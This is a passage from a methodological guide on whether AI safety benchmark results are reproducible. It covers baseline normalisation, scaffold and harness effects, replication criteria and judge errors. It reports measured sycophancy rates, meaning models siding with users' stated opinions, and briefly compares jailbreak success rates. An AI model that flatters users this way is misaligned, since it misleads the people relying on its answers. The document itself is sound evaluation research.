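Subtracting a baseline removes a batch effect only if the effect shifts the baseline and the tested model by the same amount. Even a change to the test that looks harmless can shift them differently. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gives an example involving the rule for extracting multiple-choice answers. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it answers, so a rule that takes the first answer in the response can pick up a letter from the reasoning. Taking the last answer instead cut Llama 4's error rate on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 23.3% to 7.0%, and made little difference to the other models. If a team had used Llama 4 as its baseline and switched from the first answer to the last between two campaigns, every other model would have appeared to get about 16 points worse.

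### The parallel-shift assumption

Using the difference, the ratio or the log-odds difference means assuming a different kind of shared shift in each case, and these assumptions rarely hold at the same time. For example, if unsafe rates of *s* and *b* both rise by *c* points, their difference stays the same, but their ratio changes unless the two rates started equal or *c* is zero.

Economists make the same assumption, which they call parallel trends, when they estimate a policy's effect by subtracting the change in a comparison group. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) warns that if trends are parallel in the original units, they generally won't be parallel in logarithms, and that it is often unclear which to expect. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) proves that the assumption holds on every scale only if a similar condition holds for the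 whole distribution of outcomes. If a judge scores each response for harmfulness, then for every possible score, the share of responses below it would have to change by the same number of percentage points for both models, which a team can check if it stores the scores.

All the formulas assume that one rule converts every model's old rate into its new one, and that a higher old rate always gives a higher new rate. Such a rule can't change the order of two models. If two unchanged models swap places by more than chance would explain, none of the formulas can correct the comparison, whatever scale they use.

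### Normalising one baseline against another

The team can test the assumption that the baseline shifts with the tested model by using two open-weight baselines that it knows are unchanged. It needs unchanged models because a real change in the tested model's behaviour would look the same as a shift in its score that the baseline didn't share. The team runs both baselines in each campaign, treats one as the tested model, and normalises its score against the other's. If the assumption holds, the normalised score should be the same in both campaigns.

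Suppose baseline A goes from 30% to 34% and baseline B from 20% to 23%, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to 11. If each score comes from eight runs of 300 prompts, with a within-prompt variance of 0.06 for both baselines, its standard error is 0.5 points. The change in the gap combines four scores, so its standard error is 1.0 point. Chance could easily produce a one-point change, but the 90% interval for the change in B's score relative to A's runs from −2.6 to +0.6 points, which is too wide to show that the shifts agree within two points. If the shifts really are equal, each campaign would need about 17 runs of each baseline to have an 80% chance of showing that they agree within two points.

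Biologists use a similar check to choose control genes, against which they normalise the activity of other genes. *A Pipeline to Determine RT-QPCR Control Genes for Evolutionary Studies* uses an algorithm called geNorm. The activity ratio of two ideal control genes should be similar in every sample, so geNorm measures how much each candidate's ratio to each of the others varies and takes the average. It then drops the least stable candidate and repeats. A team with several baselines can do the same, using differences in unsafe rates instead of ratios.

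#### Estimating the model-specific shift

With three or more baselines, such as three that shift by +4, +3 and −1 points, the team can separate the shift that the models share from the part specific to each model. The team can't do this with a single baseline.

1. The average, +2 points, estimates the shared shift.
2. The variance of the three shifts around this average is 7. It contains both the model-specific variance and the noise.
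3. With a standard error of 0.5 points per score, the noise variance of each shift is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. Subtracting it leaves 6.5, so the model-specific shifts have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points.
4. Squaring the average shift and subtracting a third of the total variance estimates the shared variance: 4 − 7/3 = 1.7.

When the team subtracts the average of *k* baselines, their individual shifts partly cancel out, and the earlier rule for when subtraction helps becomes

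*V*(batch) > (*V*(specific) + *V*(noise)) / *k*

Here 1.7 is less than 7/3 = 2.3, so the team should not adjust the tested model's score. However, an estimate from three baselines is very rough. The 95% interval for the standard deviation of the shifts runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate, so pooling results from several pairs of campaigns is better.

### One set of questions, four set-ups

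Gringras's study shows how badly the assumption can fail. It covers six large models, in their February 2026 versions, and four safety benchmarks. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 of them. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps:

- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and calling simple tools.
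- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the answer, which the first copy may then revise.
- Map-reduce has the model split the question into sub-questions, answer them separately and combine the results.

A scaffold is part of the harness, so switching scaffolds changes the test and leaves the model alone.

One of the benchmarks has 500 opinion questions in which the user reveals their views, and a response counts as unsafe (sycophantic) if the model sides with the user. The table gives the unsafe rates for five models. Gringras excluded the sixth, Gemini 3 Pro, because its responses had actually come from an older version, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

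| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Change from direct to map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | 52.8% | 49.8% | 67.8% | +16.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.5% | 58.4% | 54.5% | 54.2% | −3.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 58.6% | 63.0% | 69.6% | +4.2 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 67.8% | 70.0% | 68.2% | 66.6% | −1.2 points |
| Llama 4 | 89.0% | 89.2% | 84.4% | 70.2% | −18.8 points |

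In the paper's own terms, map-reduce lowered Opus's non-sycophantic rate from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%.

If a team tested Opus directly in March and through map-reduce in June, with Llama 4 as a concurrent baseline, the correct result would be no change, because Opus is the same model both times. Instead, Opus's raw score would worsen by 16.8 points and Llama 4's would improve by 18.8. Subtracting the baseline would make Opus appear 35.6 points worse, more than doubling the error. A ratio or log-odds difference would fail too, because the two models' scores move in opposite directions.

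The error would have been 20.1 points with GPT-5.2 as the baseline and 18.0 with Mistral Large 2. Only DeepSeek would have reduced it, to 12.6. The next table gives the typical error (root mean square, in points) for every combination of tested model and baseline.

| Sycophancy, compared with direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift of the five models | −0.3 | −2.2 | −0.5 |
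| Standard deviation of the shifts | 3.7 | 1.9 | 12.9 |
| Typical error of the raw change | 3.3 | 2.7 | 11.5 |
| Typical error after subtracting one baseline | 5.2 | 2.7 | 18.2 |

Subtracting a baseline never helps here because the models' shifts have so little in common. Chance explains little of the spread in those shifts under map-reduce. About 27% of the labels changed between direct and map-reduce, so each model's shift has a standard error of roughly 2.3 points. Removing that noise lowers the standard deviation of the shifts only from 12.9 to 12.7 points.

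Across all four benchmarks combined, map-reduce raised the unsafe rate by an average of 7.3 points, but the changes for individual models ranged from −0.9 to +15.5 points. The typical error is 9.6 points without normalising, 10.2 after subtracting one other model's change, and 7.9 after subtracting the average change of the other five. Using several baselines helps in this case, but it can't remove the part of the shift that is specific to the tested model.

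#### Baselines that agree with each other

Applied to the sycophancy rates, with differences in place of ratios, geNorm's procedure drops Llama 4, then Opus, then DeepSeek. This leaves GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2, whose rates stay 10.3 to 13.7 points apart in all four set-ups. A team using these two as baselines would have seen their rates move nearly in parallel and might have thought it safe to normalise. But subtracting their average shift from Opus's gives +19.1 points, which is further from the truth than the raw change.

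This check can therefore reveal a problem but can't rule one out. It is more convincing when the baselines come from different developers and differ in answer style and unsafe rate, because a shift that affects dissimilar models similarly is more likely to affect the tested model in the same way.

#### Why the models moved differently

Under map-reduce, each model writes its own sub-questions, so it partly writes its own test. Gringras searched the sub-questions for mentions of the user's politics, values or stated opinions. Opus mentioned them for 50% of the questions and Llama 4 for 26%. Opus's unsafe rate was 81% when it mentioned them and 54% when it didn't. Gringras stresses that this is only a correlation. It also doesn't explain everything, since DeepSeek mentioned these details most often (58%) but its unsafe rate rose by only 4.2 points.

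Unreadable answers also contributed to Opus's rise in unsafe responses. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the share of its responses with no readable answer rose from 0.3% to 5.7% under map-reduce, and Gringras counted these as unsafe. Leaving them out reduces the rise on those benchmarks from 14.7 to 10.7 points.

Map-reduce also tends to drop the answer options. In a traced sample, at most 4% of the sub-questions at any stage still contained them. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of the loss this recovered varied by model, from none for Llama 4 to between 40% and 91% for four others.

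#### What the equivalence tests missed

Gringras set in advance an equivalence margin of two points, the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each raised the unsafe rate by 0.8 points, and both passed the equivalence test.

The averages obscure much larger effects on individual benchmarks and models. The multi-agent scaffold raised the unsafe rate on BBQ by 7.6 points and lowered it on TruthfulQA by 4.1. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed the equivalence test. One was ReAct on sycophancy, even though DeepSeek's rate fell by 6.8 points. Map-reduce on sycophancy failed by less than a tenth of a point, even though Opus and Llama 4 had shifted by 17 and 19 points. An equivalence test on the average of several models therefore can't replace a comparison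 of their individual shifts.

#### Changing the answer format

A separate experiment gave five of the models 220 matched questions, once as multiple choice and once as open-ended. The unsafe rate was lower with the open-ended format, by 19.6 points on sycophancy, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 4.8 on BBQ. On MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, the error rate was 9.2 points higher. Software read the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so these shifts combine the effects of format and scoring.

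| Sycophancy | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42.9% | 40.0% | −2.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 25.0% | −32.9 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 67.9% | 51.4% | −16.4 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 77.9% | 46.4% | −31.4 points |
| Llama 4 | 85.0% | 70.7% | −14.3 points |

The shifts for GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2, the most stable pair across scaffolds, now differ by 28.5 points. Opus and Mistral, whose shifts differed by 18 points under map-reduce, moved by almost the same amount. These rates come from only 70 questions, but the 28.5-point gap is still more than twice its standard error, cautiously estimated at about 11 points. A pair of baselines that passes the check for one kind of change may fail it for another, so the team should repeat the check whenever it changes a different part of the test.

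On BBQ, the models gave so few unsafe responses that their rates could hardly have fallen by the same amount. GPT-5.2's rate fell by 9.2 points, from 10.0% to 0.8%. DeepSeek's rate started at 3.3%, so it couldn't have fallen that far, even though it reached zero.

#### Limits that Gringras disclosed

The most serious problem is a conflict of interest, because Gringras built the evaluation software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models. When Opus is excluded from the results, map-reduce still raises the average unsafe rate, but by 5.6 points instead of 7.3. Small choices in the software may nevertheless have favoured Opus, and Gringras asks for a replication with software built using a different model. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions.

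The scaffolds are simple versions, not production systems. Each has its own internal prompts, so the study can't separate the effect of a scaffold's design from that of its wording. A configuration error also halved the planned limit on response length for the scaffolded runs. Gringras added the sycophancy benchmark to the plan after realising that the original questions didn't measure sycophancy. The answer-format experiment was exploratory, although its design was fixed before data collection.

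Some estimates have changed since Gringras first described the study in a post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. The post gave the format gap on BBQ as 16.2 points, more than three times the current figure, and included the Gemini responses that the paper excludes. The sycophancy rates for Opus and Llama 4 are the same in the post and the paper.

### Ordinary settings that reverse two models

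Most teams would notice a switch to map-reduce between campaigns, but smaller changes could easily go unmentioned. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied such changes in *SafetyRepro*, testing three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5) on five benchmarks. They varied the prompt template, sampling temperature, number of worked examples and scoring method. Four benchmarks allowed 48 combinations of settings each, and CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, allowed 12, which makes 612 scores across the three models.

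Their rank-flip rate measures how often the settings reverse the order of two models. If model A scores higher than model B in *N*₊ of the *N* combinations and lower in *N*₋, then

rank-flip rate = min(*N*₊, *N*₋) / *N*

The rate is 0% if the order never reverses and 50% if each model wins half the time. The table gives the highest rate for any pair of models and how many of the six possible orderings of the three models appeared.

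| Benchmark | Highest rank-flip rate | Written answers only | Orderings seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 5 |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 25.0% | 4 |
| ToxiGen (recognising hate speech) | 35.4% | 36.1% | 5 |
| XSTest (needless refusals) | 29.2% | 36.1% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | – | 3 |

The first column of rates combines results scored from the model's written answer with results scored from the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Restricting the comparison to written answers lowers the rates for TruthfulQA and BBQ, but reversals remain on every benchmark.

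An evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models on XSTest by choosing the settings, though one ranking appeared only at a temperature of 0.7. Larger models may be more stable on this benchmark. Li and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and a 34-billion-parameter Yi with four of the combinations, and the range of XSTest scores shrank from 35 to 7 points for Qwen and from 14 to 2 for Yi. The ranges stayed large on TruthfulQA and BBQ.

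Two equally good models could swap places in about half the combinations by chance, so a high rank-flip rate doesn't prove that the models shifted differently. With about 295 questions per benchmark, gaps of a few points are often noise, so the size of a reversal matters more than the flip rate. On TruthfulQA with the simplest prompt, Yi came first by at least 15 points when the harness scored written answers, but last when it compared probabilities. The order under each method was the same on three random subsets of the questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

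#### A bug fix as a second campaign

Li and colleagues had to rerun the whole experiment after finding eight bugs. The worst bug cut off the end of long prompts, which could remove the question. The two runs are in effect separate campaigns on the same models with different versions of the harness.

On average, the fixes changed Qwen's scores by −0.6 points, Mistral's by −1.0 and Yi's by +3.5, and one of Yi's scores moved by 51 points. A team using Qwen and Mistral as baselines would have seen the two averages shift almost equally, to within half a point, and concluded that Yi had changed by about four points relative to them.

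#### Three packages with the same settings

The study also ran Qwen 2.5 through three widely used evaluation packages with the same nominal settings: greedy decoding, no worked examples and 300 questions. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Package | How it selects the model's answer | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Compares the probabilities of the full answer texts | 54.0% | – |
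| HELM | Joins the question and answers, then ranks the candidates by probability | 38.3% | 9.0% |
| Inspect | Lists lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters | 32.3% | 31.7% |

The gaps, 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, are far larger than chance would produce with 300 questions. But the packages partly measure different things. A model can pick the right option from a list and still assign a higher probability to the text of a common misconception. The packages also format the conversation differently and may have drawn different questions, so Li and colleagues don't attribute the gaps to any single cause.

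Neither HELM nor Inspect is consistently stricter. Qwen got more answers wrong with HELM on TruthfulQA and far more wrong with Inspect on BBQ, so a team can't assume that the offset between two packages on one benchmark will hold on another. Because only one model was tested with all three packages, the experiment can't show whether a baseline would have removed the gaps.

### What to do when the check fails

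If the baselines disagree, the team should publish the tested model's unadjusted rates alongside each baseline's shift. It can also state how large a violation of the parallel-trends assumption would overturn its conclusion, as economists do in sensitivity analyses. Suppose the tested model's rate rises by 9 points and two baselines rise by 4 and 2. The normalised rise is 6 points, so the conclusion that the model became less safe holds unless the test raised its rate by over 6 points more than it raised the baselines' average. The two-point gap between the baselines is only weak evidence against this. In the scaffold study, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 were also about two points apart, but Opus differed from their average by 19.

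If the shifts are parallel on only part of the benchmark, a team can restrict the comparison to that part, such as the multiple-choice questions or the categories in which all the baselines moved together. It should choose the subset using the baselines' results, before it looks at the tested model's. The result then applies only to that subset. The team can drop an unstable baseline in the same way, but if it discards outliers until the remaining baselines agree, their agreement means little.

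The most reliable way to find out whether a new model is safer than an old one is to test both in the same campaign. If the team wants to know whether a hosted model has changed since March, it can rerun the model with the harness and the judge used in March, provided both still work.

Even a comparison within one campaign applies only to the set-up used. Opus's unsafe rate on sycophancy was 38.0 points below Llama 4's when the models answered directly, but only 2.4 points below under map-reduce. Both figures are correct, so the team should test the models in the set-up closest to how people will use them.

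## Deciding whether a safety result has been reproduced

After a team has measured the noise in both campaigns, traced the faults it could find and checked its baselines, it still has to decide whether the second campaign reproduced the first one's result. "The result" can mean the unsafe rate, the gap to a baseline, the ranking of several models, or whether a model passes a limit, and a second campaign can confirm one of these and contradict another.

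### Four claims in one result

Suppose the first campaign gives the tested model an unsafe rate of 4.5% and the baseline 5.0%, and the release limit is 5%. The team has decided that a change of up to one percentage point in the model's score or in its gap from the baseline doesn't matter. Each row shows a possible second campaign, with enough prompts that random variation is negligible.

| Tested model | Baseline | Same score? | Same gap? | Tested model still safer? | Still passes? |
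|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3.0% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4.7% | 9.0% | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4.8% | 4.6% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5.2% | 5.8% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Any of the four claims can fail while the others hold. A more lenient judge could lower both rates by two points without affecting the other three claims. A half-point lead can disappear even if neither score moves much, and a model just below the limit can cross it through a change that would otherwise be too small to matter.

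A pass is especially unreliable when the score is close to the limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, a model's true unsafe rate is 4%, and each campaign uses 300 fresh prompts. About 15% of campaigns will find a rate above the limit, so two campaigns will disagree about one time in four. A campaign that finds 12 unsafe responses passes, but its 95% interval is 2.3% to 6.9%, so the true rate could be above the limit. A firmer claim is that the whole interval lies below the limit, which requires seven or fewer unsafe responses in 300.

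Long rankings rarely repeat exactly. If ten models each have a 90% chance of staying ahead of the next one down, and these chances are independent, the full order repeats only 39% of the time. Claims about the top and bottom of a ranking are more reliable, as the rankings by Khan and Hadfield-Menell showed. For comparing a pair of models, the rank-flip rate is more useful than whether the whole list matches.

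### Criteria from the replication literature

Psychologists and biologists have long disagreed about what counts as a successful replication. Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, collected 50 metrics from 49 large replication projects and 97 methodological papers, and concluded that each metric addresses a different question. They also cite a simulation study that compared several criteria and found that none was clearly better than the others.

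The choice of criterion can decide whether a result counts as reproduced. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers and applied seven criteria to the results. The table covers the effects that the original papers reported as positive and gave as numbers (101 for the first criterion, 97 for the others).

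| Criterion | Effects that replicated |
|---|---|
| Same direction | 79% |
| Original and replication combined are significant | 62% |
| New effect inside a 95% prediction interval from the original | 58% |
| Same direction and significant | 43% |
| New effect inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 43% |
| Original effect inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 18% |
| New effect at least as large as the original | 3% |

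#### Direction and significance

According to *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026), a result is usually considered replicated if the second study finds an effect with the same sign as the first, significant at the 5% level. Heyard and colleagues cite a review of 50 psychology replications published in 2013, 44 of which judged success by whether the two studies reached the same conclusion about significance.

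For safety scores, this criterion only makes sense for a gap between a model and its baseline, because a single unsafe rate has no direction. Matching direction alone is a weak test, since pure noise would pass half the time. Also requiring the gap to be significant makes the result depend on the number of prompts. Suppose a tested model scores 5% and its baseline 10%, with 300 independent prompts each (p = 0.02). Even if those are the true rates, a second campaign of the same size has only about a 65% chance of finding a significant gap, so about one faithful repeat in three would count as a failure.

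Low power doesn't explain every failure, though. Errington and colleagues calculated that about 87% of their replications should have been significant if the original effects were right, but 43% were. The median new effect was 85% smaller than the original. A developer who publishes the largest of several gaps should also expect it to shrink when replicated, because luck probably helped make it the largest. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) mentions a criterion designed for this problem, the "skeptical p-value", which penalises a replication for finding a smaller effect.

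Statistical significance is an even worse criterion when the original claim is that there is no difference, such as "the new model is as safe as the old one". Two small campaigns can both miss a real gap and appear to confirm each other. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) re-examined the null results from the cancer project. Counting two non-significant results as a successful replication gave a success rate of 73%, but only one pair of studies passed an equivalence test. Even with unrealistically generous margins, fewer than 40% of pairs passed.

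#### Overlapping intervals

Two results can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so the common check for overlap is too lenient. With 30 unsafe responses in 300 in one campaign and 48 in 300 in the next, the standard intervals overlap (6.6% to 13.4% and 11.9% to 20.1%), but the difference is significant (p = 0.03).

Checking whether the second score falls inside the first campaign's 95% interval is too strict, because that interval doesn't account for noise in the second campaign. If nothing has changed and both campaigns are the same size, the second score falls inside the interval only 83% of the time. The reverse check, whether the first score falls inside the second campaign's interval, would penalise a team for running more prompts, because it gets harder to pass as the second campaign grows.

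#### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval includes the noise in both campaigns. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, define it as the range of results that chance alone would produce in a replication and show how to calculate it when the two studies have different sample sizes. For unsafe rates, a simple approximation is the first score plus or minus 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the campaigns' standard errors.

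In the opening example, the unsafe rate was 4% in March and 7% in June. The table shows how the interval around the March rate depends on the design.

| March | June | 95% prediction interval | Is 7% inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts | 300 new prompts | 0.9% to 7.1% | Just |
| 300 prompts | 3,000 new prompts | 1.7% to 6.3% | No |
| 300 prompts | The same 300 prompts | 2.2% to 5.8% | No |
| 50 prompts | 300 new prompts | 0% to 9.9% | Yes |

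The interval for the same prompts assumes that a third of the variance is within prompts, as in the earlier pilot example. With only 50 prompts in March, almost any low score in June would count as consistent. An imprecise first result is easy to "reproduce", so a prediction interval is better for detecting a discrepancy than for establishing agreement.

#### Equivalence within a margin

An equivalence test avoids this problem because noisy data make it harder to pass. *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (2022) rearranges the test to give the range in which the second score must fall:

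first score ± (margin − *z* × SE of the difference)

For a 90% interval, *z* is 1.645. With a first score of 10%, a three-point margin and the earlier paired standard error of 1.4 points, the second score must be within about 0.7 points of the first. On 300 prompts, that means 28 to 32 unsafe responses. With the unpaired standard error of about 2.5 points, the allowed difference is negative, so no second score could pass. A team can do this calculation in a minute, before paying for the campaign.

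Equivalence is the best of these criteria for a claim that a score or a gap has stayed the same.

### When attack success rates are comparable

All of these criteria assume that the two numbers measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often false for attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that an attack succeeded. The paper treats each observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, testers must specify what counts as success, which population of requests the prompts represent, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources. They also need a rule for combining several attempts into one result per request.

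Chouldechova and colleagues then set two conditions for a meaningful comparison:

- **Conceptual coherence.** The two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had.
- **Measurement validity.** The observed rates must accurately measure those probabilities.

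One published study compared two jailbreak methods on the same model. The first method scored 89% and the second 31%, and the researchers concluded that the first was more effective. But for the first method they collected 392 responses to each request and judged only the most harmful-looking one, while for the second they judged a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98%. The first method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two scores.

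The same mistake can occur when two campaigns count a prompt as failed if any run fails, but one campaign runs each prompt more times than the other, as the *V³AST-Bench* scores showed.

The second condition can fail even when both tests use the same judge. In another example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give unsafe responses to half the prompts, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But it flags 46% of the first model's responses as unsafe and 60% of the second's. These figures imply that the judge correctly flags 76% of the first model's unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. They therefore recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model.

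They present the two conditions as sufficient, and a team can sometimes manage with less. If it retests one model and the judge's error rates haven't changed, an unchanged model should score about the same, even if the judge is poor. The team can then use the scores to look for a change in the model, but this isn't enough to support the score itself or a claim that the model passes a limit.

### Five verdicts

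The team should first confirm that both campaigns tested the same version of the model and defined the score in the same way. If they didn't, the second campaign did not test the first one's result. The team then compares the 90% interval for the change in score with a margin it chose in advance, here two points.

| Verdict | Rule | Example, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | The interval for the change in the score lies inside the margin | −0.8 to +1.2 |
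| Reproduced after a documented correction | The interval lies inside the margin once the team has fixed a fault it can identify | +3.1 to +5.5 before, −0.9 to +1.3 after |
| Reproduced only relative to the baseline | The score has changed by more than the margin, but the interval for the change in the gap lies inside it | Score +2.4 to +4.6, gap −1.1 to +1.5 |
| Not reproduced | The intervals for both the score and the gap lie wholly outside the margin | Score +2.4 to +4.6, gap +2.2 to +5.0 |
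| Undetermined for lack of precision | The interval crosses the edge of the margin | −1.0 to +3.4 |

Each claim needs its own verdict. For example, if the score has clearly changed but the interval for the gap crosses the edge of the margin, the score is not reproduced and the gap is undetermined. The third verdict also requires baselines that have passed the check for parallel shifts. A claim about the order of two models is reproduced if both campaigns' intervals for the gap between them lie on the same side of zero, not reproduced if they lie on opposite sides, and undetermined otherwise. A claim that a model passes is judged the same way, with the limit in place of zero.

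The correction in the second verdict is easy to abuse, because a team that dislikes a disagreement can keep looking for faults until the scores match. The team should justify the fix from the code or the transcripts, apply it to every model in both campaigns, and publish the scores from before and after. OpenAI's December 2025 document does not meet this standard. On the filtered jailbreak test, gpt-5.2-instant had an unsafe rate of 12.2%, compared with 2.4% for its predecessor. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader and the rest to a real regression, but gave no corrected rate to compare later scores with.

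The rules give these verdicts for two cases from earlier sections:

- **The institutes' pilot.** On GSM8K, Singapore's score reproduced the US score after a documented correction (the interval for the difference is −1.4 to +1.0 points), while the UK's agreement with the US is undetermined (−2.9 to −0.3). The SQuAD 2.0 scores get no verdict, because the institutes used different prompts on purpose.
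- **The gpt-5.1-thinking scores.** The categories that moved are undetermined, because OpenAI published no prompt counts, and those that didn't move may be copies. On sexual content, even the order relative to gpt-5.1-instant reversed.

The pilot also shows a bias towards looking for errors when results disagree. The institutes checked their code and transcripts because their scores differed. If all three harnesses had had the same parsing fault, the scores would have agreed and probably nobody would have looked. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the pilot led the institutes to discuss registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

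### Agreement under a shared faulty judge

Errington and colleagues point out that a finding can be replicable but invalid, because the same design flaw can affect the original experiment and every repeat. In safety testing, the most likely shared flaw is the judge. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 1%, and the judge catches 95% of unsafe responses but also flags 8% of safe ones. Two campaigns of 10,000 prompts each would both report an unsafe rate of about 8.9%. These results would easily pass an equivalence test with a one-percentage-point margin, even though both are almost nine times the true rate.

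A judge's instructions can mislead in a similar way. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* tested 12 versions of the instructions with a single judge model. The unsafe rate for one tested model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from rewording the instructions without changing their structure or framing. Two campaigns that both used the strictest version would agree, as would two that both used the most lenient, but neither agreement would show which version was right.

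A wrong ranking can also be reproduced. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. A second team could confirm either ranking, depending on which judge it used.

In OpenAI's tests with images, a grader error may have been reproduced along with the score. In November 2025, OpenAI reported an unsafe rate of 6.4% for gpt-5.1-thinking on self-harm, up from 2.4% for gpt-5-thinking, and called it a regression. The December document gives the same 6.4%. While preparing GPT-5.2, OpenAI read the failures on this test, found false positives caused by the grader, and decided that the new model met its launch requirements. Some of the earlier regression could also have come from the grader. Reading the responses revealed this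 possibility, which could not be seen from the matching scores.

The prompts can be at fault instead. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that one study had used to test violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many campaigns could reproduce a high "unsafe" rate on those prompts even though answering most of them would not clearly break the rules.

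### Same protocol or varied protocol

An exact repeat, with the same prompts, harness, settings and judge, is the best way to find out whether the model has changed or someone made a mistake. But it copies every flaw in the original and supports a claim only about that set-up.

Deliberately varying the protocol tests whether the claim holds more widely. If the results then contradict the claim, it may be wrong, or it may hold only under narrower conditions than people assumed. The pilot's SQuAD 2.0 scores illustrate the second possibility. The institutes reported the spread of scores across prompting strategies and found that this described the model more fully than a single score would.

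The summary of a varied test should include the spread between set-ups as well as the average. Suppose a tested model's unsafe rate is below its baseline's by 6, 5, 4 and 1 points in four set-ups. The average gap is −4.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.4 to −0.6, so the tested model is safer on average. But someone who plans to use a fifth set-up needs the prediction interval, which runs from −11.7 to +3.7, so the tested model could well be less safe than its baseline there. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* makes the same distinction for replications at many sites, and notes that criteria for a single pair of studies ignore differences between replications.

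Another kind of variation is to measure something closer to actual use. OpenAI's November document gives both benchmark and live-traffic results for emotional reliance. On the benchmark of difficult conversations, gpt-5.1-thinking's unsafe rate was slightly worse than its predecessor's (21.5% against 18.8%). In early measurements on live traffic, the new model did better, with what OpenAI calls high statistical confidence. The two results are compatible because the benchmark concentrates on near-worst cases and the live measurement covers ordinary ones. Repeating the benchmark exactly would not have revealed the improvement in live traffic.

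An exact repeat should come before any variations, because otherwise the team can't tell whether a different result comes from the variation or from an error in one of the campaigns. How much variation is then needed depends on the claim. A claim that one model is safer than another needs a lot, because customers will use both models in set-ups that nobody tested, whereas a claim that a model passes a limit defined for one protocol needs little.

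### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the European Commission says providers can rely on its safety chapter to comply with the AI Act's obligations for models with systemic risk. The chapter's drafters assumed these obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text.

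Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Code defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain "consistent model evaluation results" with "the same input data, computational techniques, code, and model evaluation conditions", which is the exact repeat described above. It places varying the conditions under internal validity, with examples that include rerunning evaluations in different environments and changing individual parts of the evaluation. External validity concerns whether the results predict behaviour outside the test.

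The Code doesn't set a margin or specify how consistent the results must be. It also doesn't require anyone to repeat an evaluation, so a company could meet the reproducibility requirement with one that others could repeat but nobody has. The company may demonstrate reproducibility through independent reproductions, but it may also use peer review, securely give the EU's AI Office enough data, code and documentation, or use public tools and standards.

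Elsewhere, the Code lets a company use a reference model as a baseline. The company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, its benchmark scores are no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The web edition specifies that these benchmarks measure capabilities, so a lower score suggests less risk. This status exempts the company from having independent evaluators test the new model for the risk in question.

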